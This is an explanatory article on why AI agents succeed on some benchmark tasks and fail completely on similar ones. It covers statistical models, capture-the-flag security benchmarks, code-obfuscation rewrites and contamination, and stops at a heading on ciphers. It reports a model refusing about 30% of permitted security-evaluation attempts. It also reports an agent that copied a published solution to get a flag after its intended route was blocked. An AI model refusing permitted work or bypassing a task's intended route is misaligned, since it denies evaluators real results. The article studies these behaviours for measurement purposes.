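# When AI agents succeed on a few tasks and fail completely on similar ones: general capability or task-specific artifact?

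## Success concentrated on a few tasks, and what could explain it

AI agents often succeed every time on one task and never on another that seems to need the same skill. In the household simulations of *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for example, a robot system cooked hot dogs in all ten attempts but made pizza in none of ten. An agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that acts in several steps through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot arm. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with a rule for what counts as success, and usually report the average over all tasks. An average of 50% could come from an agent that succeeds about half the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

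All-or-nothing records are common. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that judges solutions automatically. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 79.7% of the problems. Part of this consistency may come from the low temperature (0.3) used in the experiment. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0.3 a model mostly repeats its likeliest answer, right or wrong.

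We need to know the cause of such a record to predict how the agent will do on its next task. If the failed tasks were too hard, a somewhat stronger model will probably pass them. If the agent succeeded by picking up a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training, its successes may not carry over to new tasks at all. If the grader was faulty, the failures are little evidence of what the agent can do.

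### Success probability and two kinds of zero

The basic quantity is the success probability, the chance that one attempt by a given agent at a given task succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines it for a fixed configuration of model, surrounding software, environment and grader. For a given task, this probability is fixed but unknown, and repeated attempts only estimate it. If C of N attempts succeed, the observed pass rate is C/N, and two tasks with the same success probability can easily show different pass rates when N is small. The success probability depends on the agent as well as the task, so another agent may have a higher one on the same task.

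A task with no observed successes may be a chance zero or a structural zero. In a chance zero, the agent could have succeeded, but every attempt happened to fail. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. In a structural zero, this agent has practically no chance of succeeding in this setting.

The distinction comes from general statistics. *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective* illustrates it with days worked while sick. Some workers have none because they were never sick, which makes their zero structural. Others have none because they stayed home when they were sick. The two groups look the same in the data.

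Zero inflation means more zeros than one shared success rate, or a smooth spread of rates, would produce. The simplest formula for it is the zero-inflated binomial, which *Geospatial modeling of pre-intervention nodule prevalence of Onchocerca volvulus in Ethiopia* applies to surveys of river blindness, where a site may have no cases in reality or merely none in the sample. For agents, let π be the share of tasks that are structural zeros, and let p be the success probability on all the others. Then

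P(0 successes in N) = π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^N

and, for any number of successes y above zero,

P(y successes in N) = (1 − π) · C(N, y) · p^y · (1 − p)^(N − y),

where C(N, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the N attempts succeed. The first term of the upper formula covers the structural zeros and the second the chance zeros.

On a benchmark of 20 tasks with ten attempts each, an agent with a 25% chance of success on every task (π = 0, p = 0.25) has a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of failing all ten attempts at any given task, so it should fail completely on about one task. An agent with the same 25% average that always succeeds on five tasks (π = 0.75, p = 1) fails completely on the other fifteen. Ten attempts per task are enough to distinguish the two agents, because the first would fail completely on fifteen or more tasks less than once in a hundred trillion runs of the benchmark.

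Real cases are seldom so clear, because p on the remaining tasks is usually well below 1, and the lower it is, the weaker the evidence that a task with no successes is a structural zero. Suppose half of all tasks are structural zeros and the agent has a 30% chance of success per attempt on each of the rest. A task with no success in five attempts then has an 86% chance of being a structural zero, rising to 97% after ten failures. If the agent's chance on the rest is only 5%, five failures raise the probability from the initial 50% to just 56%.

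### Eleven zeros in a published table

ActiveVision, a benchmark that Zhang, Tao and colleagues released in July 2026 in *An Exam for Active Observers*, makes a good test. It has 17 visual tasks, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the closed loops in a tangle. A program draws the geometry, so the right answer is known exactly, and an image generator redraws it as a realistic photograph. Each task has five different images, and each model answers once per image, so the "five attempts" are single tries at five different instances of the task. In the main test the models had no tools.

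OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, had the best model score, solving 9 of the 85 images. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, so it seems to lack the skill that each of those tasks requires.

Most of the eleven tasks on which GPT-5.5 failed every image would be expected even if all the tasks were equally hard for it. It got nine of 85 images right, or 10.6%. A model with exactly that chance on every image would fail all five images of a task with probability 0.894^5, or 57%, so it would fail completely on about 9.7 of the 17 tasks on average. The observed eleven is well within the normal variation of about two tasks either way. The successes are not very unusual either. GPT-5.5 did best at counting matching dot patterns, where it got three of five images right. At a uniform 10.6%, a model would do that well on at least one of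 17 tasks about 16% of the time.

The zero-inflated formula fits the same results a little better, with best-fitting values of π ≈ 0.48 and p ≈ 0.20. Those values would make roughly eight of the eleven zeros structural. But the data are only 2.4 times as probable under them as under the uniform rate, which is weak support for a formula with an extra adjustable parameter. With only five images per task, the results are consistent with either eight structural zeros or none.

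A single zero is even weaker evidence. After N straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 0 of 5 the limit is 45%, because a model that solves 45% of a task's images still fails five in a row about one time in twenty. For 0 of 10 it is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 straight failures. The textbook error bar, the square root of p(1 − p)/N, misses this uncertainty because its width is zero when the observed rate p is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against such error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points, because they usually understate the uncertainty dramatically at that size.

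More images per task would make it much clearer whether success rates differ between tasks. With 30 images per task and a uniform success rate of 10.6%, we would expect fewer than one of the 17 tasks to have no successes, so eleven such tasks would be strong evidence that the rates differ.

### Estimating many tasks together

The beta-binomial model covers the cases between one uniform success rate and a sharp split into possible and impossible tasks. Each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). If both parameters are large, the tasks have similar success probabilities. If both are below 1, the curve is highest near 0 and 1, and agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail most tasks. The values fitted to Zhou and colleagues' programming problems were far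 below 1.

The chance of no success in N attempts is now the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to N − 1. With α = 0.42 and β = 3.58, which keeps the mean close to GPT-5.5's average, the formula predicts about 11.5 tasks with no successes on ActiveVision. So a smooth spread of difficulty, with no impossible tasks, explains the observed zeros as well as a separate group of impossible tasks does.

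*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) took 80 recorded attempts per task for a range of models, hid all but five, and used beta distributions, or mixtures of them, to predict performance over 60 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for the naive method, which treats each observed pass rate as the true one. On sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the errors were 4.8 and 12.9 points. With five attempts on 30 tasks, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The method recovers the overall distribution of pass rates across tasks, but it is much less useful for determining whether a particular failed task is impossible for the model.

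These calculations also assume that attempts at the same task are independent, like separate coin tosses, but they often aren't. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts would, especially with agents. Adding a beta-binomial term for this extra variation markedly improved the fit on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, and on a mathematics competition. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the plain binomial model had badly understated the uncertainty. On *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems look for known software vulnerabilities, the beta-binomial model also predicted held-out results far better than the plain binomial one, by 155 points on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 21. If attempts tend to fail together, ten failures are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and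 the limits given above are too tight.

Hierarchical models extend the idea to data with several levels, such as attempts within tasks within subject areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the log-odds of success in each group scatter around a common mean. Fitting the model pulls each group's estimate towards that mean, most strongly where data are few, which statisticians call partial pooling. For example, the beta distribution above gives an estimated success probability of 4.7% instead of 0% for a task with 0 of 5 successes, and 38% instead of 60% for one with 3 of 5. HiBayES also compares statistical models by how well they are expected to predict new data, so an analyst can check whether adding a separate component for structural zeros improves the model. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters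 for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which compares four ways of computing uncertainty, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark when data were scarce.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular zero is structural has little choice but to repeat the task. Repetition does less to make a benchmark average more precise. The variance of that average comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from luck within each task, and more attempts reduce only the second part. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the error bar on the median model's average by at most 14%, so an evaluator who wants a more precise average should add more tasks.

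### One ability with a steep curve

Suppose the attempts are plentiful and the zeros are real. It is tempting to conclude that the agent lacks a general skill and has only learned certain tasks. That does not follow, and item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school examinations, explains why. Its standard formula is

logit P = a(θ − b).

Here P is the probability of success, and logit P is the log of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). θ is the agent's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. The slope a controls how sharply P falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The table shows one agent with θ = 0 on five tasks.

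| Difficulty b | P with slope a = 1 | P with slope a = 5 | Chance of 0 in 10 attempts, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 99.3% | about 0% |
| −0.5 | 62% | 92% | about 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | 45% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% | 94% |

With the gentle slope, the agent looks mediocre on every task. A steeper slope makes the same agent almost certain to succeed on two tasks and fail on another, even though a single number, its ability, still describes it completely. The probability of success depends only on a(θ − b), the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty, so widely spaced difficulties have the same effect as a steep slope.

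Differences in task length alone can produce such a slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* shows that results on a 2025 suite of research-engineering tasks fit a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 94% of five-minute tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The paper suggests this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

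If a single ability explains an agent's results, success must follow the order of difficulty. An agent that reliably solves hard tasks and never solves easier ones of the same kind does not fit the formula, however steep the slope. This is a test only if difficulty is measured independently of the agent's own results. Otherwise, the failed tasks can be labelled "difficult" after the fact, and the formula fits every record. Difficulty can be estimated from the results of other AI models, and researchers have fitted item response models to real agents this way. It can also be rated from what each task demands, separately from any results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* describes such a system, ADeLe, which scores tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is, and uses the scores to predict success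 on unseen tasks.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

The first candidate explanation is therefore a threshold on general ability, meaning a skill that carries over to new tasks that need it, regardless of their wording or familiarity. *From Simple to Impossible* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Six agents fetched and analysed data from the US communications regulator's broadband database. They completed 52% of the downloads that needed a single file and none that needed several. Task complexity accounted for the failures, while more specific instructions made no significant difference. On the simplest task, the failure rate of Anthropic's Claude models fell from 76% to 4% within about a year, as would be expected if the threshold moved as the models improved. The complete failure on downloads of several files could still have another cause, such as a limit on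 the number of steps.

An agent may instead rely on a brittle heuristic, a rule that works for only some cases of a skill. In two ActiveVision tasks, the agent must list the panels that differ between two pictures. At its three highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 answered "none" almost every time, so it never flagged identical panels as different but missed every real difference. Only a complete list counts as correct, so it scored zero on both tasks.

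An agent has learned a spurious association when it links a feature of a task to an answer or action because the two went together in training, even though the feature isn't what makes the answer right. For example, an agent might learn to run a certain command whenever a certain file name appears, and it would then look skilled on every test with that file name. Contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in the training data, leads to the extreme case, in which the wording of the whole task cues a memorised answer. Zhou and colleagues chose the newest available problems to reduce this risk, but this does not remove it.

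Sometimes the results reflect a task artifact, which is a feature of the task, grader or environment that lets an agent succeed without the skill being tested or makes it fail despite having that skill. LeetCode's judge can cause both errors. Its hidden tests are not exhaustive, so a wrong program may pass. It also enforces time limits, and identical code may meet the limit on one submission and exceed it on the next. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 7.3% of runs ended with a verdict that the program had exceeded the time limit.

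The remaining explanation is that the agent had too few attempts or too small a budget. More attempts give the agent more chances to succeed without changing its probability of success on each attempt. A larger budget, meaning more time, text or tool use within one attempt, can raise that probability.

Rewriting the tasks in two ways helps to separate the five explanations. A meaning-preserving variant looks different but can be solved by the same method. A counterfactual variant changes the rules, so the correct answer is different even though the task looks familiar.

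| Explanation | More attempts | Larger budget | Meaning-preserving variant | Counterfactual variant | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a general ability | Some successes just above the threshold, none far above it | Success spreads to the next-hardest tasks | Little change | Little change if the new rules are no harder | Same order of difficulty; stronger models get further |
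| Brittle heuristic | Zeros stay where the rule fails | Little change unless the agent finds another method | Success holds only where the rule still works | Errors are the ones the rule would give | Models with other rules fail elsewhere |
| Spurious association | The same wrong answer returns | Little change | Success drops when the cue disappears | The familiar, now wrong, answer returns | Similar training data, similar successes |
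| Task artifact | Zeros stay | No change, or more use of a loophole | No change while the flaw remains | No change while the flaw remains | Strong and weak models fail, or pass, together |
| Too few attempts or too small a budget | Successes appear at a low rate | Success appears where attempts had been cut off | Change within the range of luck | Change within the range of luck | Chance zeros fall on different tasks; budget zeros on the longest |

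The table shows tendencies, and several of its cells match. Running more attempts can only rule out chance, since three of the explanations predict that tasks with no successes will keep failing. Testing variants of a task can distinguish more of the explanations, provided the rewriting hasn't accidentally made the task harder and each version is attempted several times. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* tested agents built on 14 models, running each task five times with the instructions worded differently each time. That is a sensible way to measure reliability in use, but when an agent passes a task three times and fails it twice, it is hard to tell whether luck or wording made the difference.

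ActiveVision provides some of the evidence listed in the table. The test is unlikely to be broken, because human participants solved an average of at least four out of five images on each of the 17 tasks. Cues in the question text explain little, because GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 items with the image removed, the same number it solved with the image at its lowest effort setting. Reasoning budget mattered somewhat. Accuracy rose from 2.4% at the lowest setting to 10.6% at the highest, while the cost per image rose almost a hundredfold.

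Zhang and colleagues report that the six models they tested succeeded on only weakly overlapping sets of images. This is little evidence that each model uses a different heuristic, because the second-best model solved only seven images, and chance alone would make fewer than one of them coincide with GPT-5.5's nine. The tasks that every model failed are more informative. All six models failed every image on five tasks, whereas about three such tasks would be expected if all models had the same success rate on all tasks. Three of the five require an ordered list of everything met along a path. In 18 test runs, covering five models at several effort settings, none of the 270 answers to the same 15 images gave a completely correct path, which luck does not explain.

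A weak general ability might still explain the results. The shortest path has six steps, and a model with a one-in-three chance of getting each step right would complete it about once in 730 tries. Consistent with this, the models mostly lost the path within the first one or two steps. Scoring models on the steps they complete, or adding paths of two and three steps, would show whether success declines with path length, as we would expect if it depended on a single ability.

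Without tools, GPT-5.5 solved one of the 25 path-following images and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved none. When both models could write and run their own image-analysis code, GPT-5.5 again solved one, but Fable 5 solved ten. Whatever blocked Fable 5 on those ten images made them structural zeros only when it had no tools.

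## Security challenges attempted repeatedly and then rewritten

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find a secret string, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or system. The agent succeeds if the string it submits matches the flag.

A program can do this check, so evaluators can run the same challenge many times and estimate the probability of solving it. ActiveVision did not allow this because it gave only one try per image. Much of the research uses two public benchmarks. Intercode takes its challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, while Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions.

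### Ten attempts at each challenge

Government institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two openly released models, labelled E and F, on security challenges for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Each model had ten attempts at each of 79 Intercode and 40 Cybench challenges. The agents could run commands and Python code, and each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

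| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success rate on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Intercode tasks with both successes and failures | 39 of 79 | 45 of 79 |
| Failed Cybench attempts that used up the token budget | 81% | 19% |
| Intercode failures in which a keyword search found signs of an environment fault | 13% | 40% |

The success rates come from runs at temperature 1.0, whereas the institutes' standard setting was 0.7, so they match the other rows only roughly.

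Model E's chance of success clearly varied across Intercode tasks. If it had been 67.5% on every task, the model would be expected to pass all ten attempts or fail all ten on one or two of the 79 tasks, but it did so on 40. Model F did so on 34, where a uniform rate would give fewer than one. On the remaining tasks, about half of the total, each model passed some attempts and failed others, so its result on a benchmark with one attempt per task would have depended on luck.

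These numbers can be explained without a separate group of impossible tasks. If Model E's success probabilities followed a beta distribution with the same mean and the same number of mixed tasks, Model E would always succeed on about 32 tasks and always fail on about eight. The institutes also used HiBayES to compare a range of statistical models, and the best was a beta-binomial with no separate term for structural zeros.

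In the same analysis, the choice of benchmark affected success far more than anything the institutes varied. Changing the prompt made no significant difference. Removing a single tool did not either, because the agents usually did the same work with the remaining tools. When the institutes raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made about 142% more distinct tool calls on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%.

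Doubling the token budget produced almost no additional successes, even though Model E had used up its 2.5 million tokens in most of its failed Cybench attempts. Both models reached the point of diminishing returns before one million tokens. Model E used much of the rest repeating itself. It wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row in 55% of its attempts, and made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 29%. Model F stopped early more often, and gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. For these models, failing at the token limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failure.

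### Failures that may belong to the environment

The institutes also had a language model scan the Intercode transcripts, which are full logs of what the agent wrote, the tools it used and the outputs it received. The scan flagged internet access problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks (those with an average success rate below 50%) and in very few of the easy ones. Missing applications appeared about as often and usually in the same attempts. If a task needs a download and the environment blocks it, even a skilled agent may fail every time.

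However, the missing connection cannot have made all 40 tasks impossible. The two models together succeeded in about 62% of their Intercode attempts. Even if they solved every easy task every time, they must have succeeded in about a quarter of their attempts at the hard ones. Since no hard task had a success rate above 50%, those successes must have come from at least about 20 tasks.

Failure may also cause the flags. An agent that is stuck tries one thing after another, including downloads that it would have no reason to attempt if it had solved the task in a few steps. Failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, so a failed connection had many more chances to turn up in a failed attempt. The keyword search found signs of an environment fault in 40% of Model F's failures but only 13% of Model E's, although both models worked in the same environment, so the difference must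 come partly from what the agents tried to do.

The institutes examined two tasks by hand. On Task 7, each model failed all ten of its attempts. The task required a file from the internet, and the environment could not find the server, though the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. These twenty failures are almost no evidence about the models' security skills. On Task 79, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A task artifact can therefore lower a success rate without reducing it to zero, and some of the mixed records may have the same cause as the complete failures. The institutes thought more capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults.

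Automated scans for environment faults are not very reliable. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four kinds of flaw and compared their flags with human graders' judgements. The flaws were exposed answers, guessable answers, unclear answer formats and tool failures. The tool-failure scanner did worst, with an F1 score of 0.27 using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.14 using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. F1 combines the share of real faults found with the share of flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1. With GPT-5.4, the scanner found about three quarters of the real faults, but only about one in six of its flags was right.

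Failed commands occur in almost any long transcript, and the scanners lacked the information to tell a fault from an intended obstacle. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results and deliberately leaves them to install the software they need, but the scanners sometimes flagged the missing software as a flaw. The joint exercise used a different scan, but its internet flags have the same weakness, so they are better for choosing which tasks to inspect than for counting how many zeros the environment caused.

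Repairing a fault and running the tasks again is a more direct test. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Transluce, used their transcript-analysis tool Docent to find missing software packages that agents on Intercode had tried to use. Installing the packages raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%. This suggests that the environment caused about 30% of its original failures, although some results also vary by chance between runs. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also describes repairs to Intercode's software and the removal of some tasks as unsolvable.

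However, a task that every agent fails isn't necessarily broken. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail in automatically graded environments, audited nine environments in which no tested agent succeeded, and all nine accepted their reference solutions. Of 940 failures in the study, 95% were substantive and 3.1% came from the testing software.

A working reference solution shows that a task can be solved, but the grader may still reject other correct answers. In a manual check of 20 *ProbeAgent* environments, six had either a wrong expected value or an unclear output format. Some graders, for instance, required exact spacing that the instructions did not mention, so a correct answer with different spacing would fail even though the reference solution passed.

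### Attempts in which the agent refused

Agents sometimes fail because they refuse to attempt a task. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. One model, labelled B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its 710 attempts, typically entering an apology into the tool for submitting flags. It used that tool some 60,000 times across all its attempts.

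The grader recorded each of these refusals as a failure. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the command line or Python. An agent that always refuses a task gets a structural zero on it. That zero is not evidence that the agent lacks the skill, and a different prompt might remove it.

Three other models worked for a while and then stopped, often writing long messages about why they could not continue. The two newest models, each of which solved 55% of the tasks at least once, rarely did this, although 31% of the transcripts from one of them, B5, contained a warning about its developer's usage policy. The institute did not test how many refusals a different prompt would have prevented, so it is unclear how much they lowered the scores.

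### One challenge in 24 versions

Transcripts can help explain why an agent failed, but they are less useful for finding out why it succeeded. An agent may solve a challenge because it understands the code or because the code resembles something in its training data, and the transcript may look much the same either way. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) approached this problem in *Capture the Flags* by rewriting the challenges.

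Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turns one challenge written in Python into a family of meaning-preserving variants. It makes three choices:

1. It either keeps the names of variables, functions and classes or replaces them all.
2. It either inserts nothing or adds one of five kinds of material that do not affect what the program does: loops, conditional statements, functions, comments, or a combination of all four.
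3. It either leaves the result readable or passes it through an obfuscator, a program that makes code much harder to read.

Two times six times two gives 24 versions, including the original. The tool runs the reference solution on each new version to confirm that the solution still works, so the rewriting is unlikely to have broken the challenge.

Honarvar and colleagues built 16 families of challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from Intercode. They tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those three were recent in early 2026, but newer models have since overtaken them. Each configuration attempted each version five times, or 1,040 attempts per kind of rewrite and nearly 25,000 in all. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, submitted three wrong ones or used 200,000 tokens. Intercode attempts also had a limit of 50 messages.

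| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| One kind of insertion | 88.5–97.0% |
| One kind of insertion, names replaced | 81.2–96.1% |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% |
| All four combined, names replaced | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

Replacing the names in the original challenges made almost no difference to the success rate. This is evidence against a spurious association with familiar names, because an agent that depended on them would have failed without them. Misleading comments also had little effect, and the success rate with them was 97.0%.

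The four kinds of insertion lowered the success rate by 9.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 1.0 percentage points when used separately, or about 17 points in total, but by 34 points when combined. Longer code is unlikely to explain the difference, because the tool used fewer insertions of each kind in the combined version to keep the program about as long as with a single kind.

Names also mattered more when the code contained a lot of irrelevant material. Replacing them lowered scores by less than one point on the original challenges but by about eight points on the combined version. The 90% confidence intervals for the two combined versions overlap slightly, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that meaningful names help an agent find the few lines that matter, which is hardly necessary in a short program. If so, the names help the agent read the code rather than recall a memorised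 answer.

Success rates under obfuscation differed sharply between challenges, which the averages do not show. In three of the 16 families, the agent only had to run a program that came with the task, sometimes with an input. Nearly all configurations solved these three in every version, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. Assuming the agents always succeeded on those three, the other 13 families averaged only about 5–12% under obfuscation.

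The three easy families also show that solving a rewritten challenge is not always evidence of skill. An agent that only runs a program does not need to understand its code, so changing the code cannot test whether the agent understands it. A rewrite is informative only if it changes something that a weaker method would rely on.

At the other extreme, rewriting alone could produce a structural zero. The agents occasionally solved the obfuscated version of one Intercode challenge, but they never solved any of the 11 versions that combined obfuscation with other rewrites, in 65 attempts at each. The same method solves the original and all of these versions. An evaluator who had seen only the hardest versions might have concluded that the agents did not know that method.

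### Memorised flags and memorised methods

The rewrites change the code but not what the program does, so the flag is the same in all 24 versions. An agent that had memorised the flag could submit it however unreadable the code was. On the 13 families where the code mattered, success under obfuscation fell to about 5–12%, so recalling the flag alone probably explains few of the successes on the originals. This inference holds only if an agent would submit a remembered flag even when it could not read the code.

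The agents could still have memorised the method. Public write-ups explain how to solve many competition challenges, and a method learned from one works on every member of the family. Honarvar and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether an agent learned a general security skill or remembers which method goes with which task description. A counterfactual variant, with a similar description but a different vulnerability, would help to separate the two.

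In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, where no solutions could have been in the training data. Across three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in an older public benchmark. Either contamination or harder live challenges would produce such a gap, and the comparison does not separate the two.

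Lee and colleagues also told two models not to use prior knowledge of the public challenges. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. If the two sets of results were independent, this drop would be about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A model may also fail to follow such an instruction, or follow it so cautiously that it stops using legitimate knowledge too. The same study found implementation problems, such as missing files, in 26 of the public benchmark's 210 challenges. The researchers first repaired or removed the affected challenges. Otherwise, some failures on the older challenges might have had nothing to do with skill.

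### Too much work or too little skill

In Honarvar and colleagues' experiment, 97.9% of failures ended at the 200,000-token limit, 1.1% after three wrong flags, and 1% at the message limit. They conclude that the rewrites rarely led the agents to wrong answers and mostly made them work harder until they ran out of tokens.

Tool-call counts are good evidence that the combined version took extra work. Across all models, the agents made 4,440 calls on the original challenges, 4,535 after renaming and 8,776 on the combined version. Many of the additional calls searched the code for relevant passages. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added misleading cues to web challenges without changing the solution and found a similar rise in effort. Agents that still found the flag needed about 20 more turns, while the effect on success varied widely.

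The 97.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failing agent had few other ways to finish under the rules. An agent with no idea how to proceed would reach the limit just as one close to a solution would, unless it guessed three wrong flags first. In the joint exercise, Model E regularly used up a budget more than ten times as large, and doubling that budget hardly helped.

How a failed run ends also depends on what counts as an answer. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, 28.2% of runs that scored zero ran out of budget, while 68.4% finished but failed the scientific checks. A scientific analysis can look complete and still be wrong, whereas an agent in a capture-the-flag challenge has nothing to submit until it finds the flag, so it tends to keep working.

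Still, the token limit probably did cause some of the failures. Honarvar and colleagues set it at 200,000 because that was far more than the original challenges required, but the rewritten ones needed more work. In the joint exercise, success on Intercode rose more slowly after about 150,000 tokens but did not level off at once. Honarvar and colleagues also compared two attempts by a DeepSeek model at the same obfuscated challenge. In one, its first script worked and it went on to find the flag, so it was able to solve this version. In the other, it made a syntax error early on and then followed several wrong leads, and by the time it had a working script, it had too few tokens left to finish.

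Four of the models ran with both default and high reasoning settings, and the higher setting made little difference overall. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat and slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro. Both settings had the same limit of 200,000 tokens, and longer reasoning uses up more of it, so these results don't show whether a larger budget would help. Running the failed versions again with, say, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens would be more informative. If success rose steadily with the budget, the limited budget would be the main obstacle. If success stayed flat, as it did for Model E, the agents would need a better approach.

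### The challenges that nobody rewrote

Before the main experiment, Honarvar and colleagues needed challenges that models could already solve, since making an unsolved challenge harder would reveal little. They found 18 Cybench and 20 Intercode challenges with solutions in Python and gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 three attempts at each, again with a limit of 200,000 tokens. The models reliably solved two of the Cybench challenges and 19 of the Intercode challenges, well within the limit, and almost never solved the rest.

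Three attempts are too few to show that a particular model cannot solve a particular challenge. But four models failed almost every attempt at 17 challenges, so their average success rate on those challenges was very low, and luck does not explain the split.

A threshold on general ability would explain this pattern well. Cybench's challenges come from professional-level competitions and Intercode's from a competition for schools, so we can compare their difficulty without relying on the models' results. Most of the unsolved challenges come from the harder benchmark, as we would expect if success depended on a single ability and fell steeply as difficulty rose. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the kinds of challenge they contain and how many solutions are available online.

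Honarvar and colleagues' main experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it left out the unsolved challenges. The 16 families show how agents lose the ability to solve a challenge when its code becomes harder to read. The 16 unsolved Cybench challenges may have been hard for other reasons. Agents may have lacked a necessary piece of security knowledge, failed to connect several steps, or needed more tokens. To find out, researchers could make those challenges easier one step at a time. Cybench already divides its challenges into subtasks, which would show how far an agent gets before it fails.

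More recent models solve many more of these challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The median model found the flag in 36% of its Cybench attempts, compared with 8–11% in the joint exercise. The software and budgets differed, but an increase this large suggests that many of the earlier failures were due to the limits of those models rather than permanent features of the tasks.

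Milner and colleagues then checked how the agents had obtained their 1,056 flags. Two language models examined each transcript, and human experts resolved the unclear cases. For 72.9% of the flags, the agent had carried out an attack, and for another 10.9% it had worked out the flag by reasoning the experts could verify. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. On Cybench the unsupported share was 31%, so part of the apparent progress there may not reflect the skills the benchmark was designed to test.

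Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed somewhere in the environment, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. This agrees with the obfuscation results, where memorised flags also seemed to explain few successes. Models often differed in how they obtained the flag for the same challenge. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some flags obtained by an attack and some obtained in other ways. Solving a task can therefore be evidence of skill for one agent but not for another.

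No model found the flag in the remaining 44 challenges. Each model made only about one attempt per challenge, so these failures do not show whether a given model would succeed if it tried again.

Some successful attempts also had network faults. In one Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target system, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. In an Intercode attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a file, but the environment could not find the server. The same kind of fault stopped both models on Task 7 in the joint exercise. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the Intercode challenge as well known and produced the correct flag without the file. A grader that only compares flags counts this as a success, even though the failed download made the intended solution impossible.

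## Ciphers and planted cues, where success follows the training data

Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they usually have to guess whether it remembered an answer, as DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have done with that flag. Two lines of research avoid this problem. One uses shift ciphers, simple codes that all work the same way, though some appear online far more often than others. In the other, researchers planted a misleading cue in an agent's training data and tested what the agent had learned from it.

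### One method for 25 ciphers

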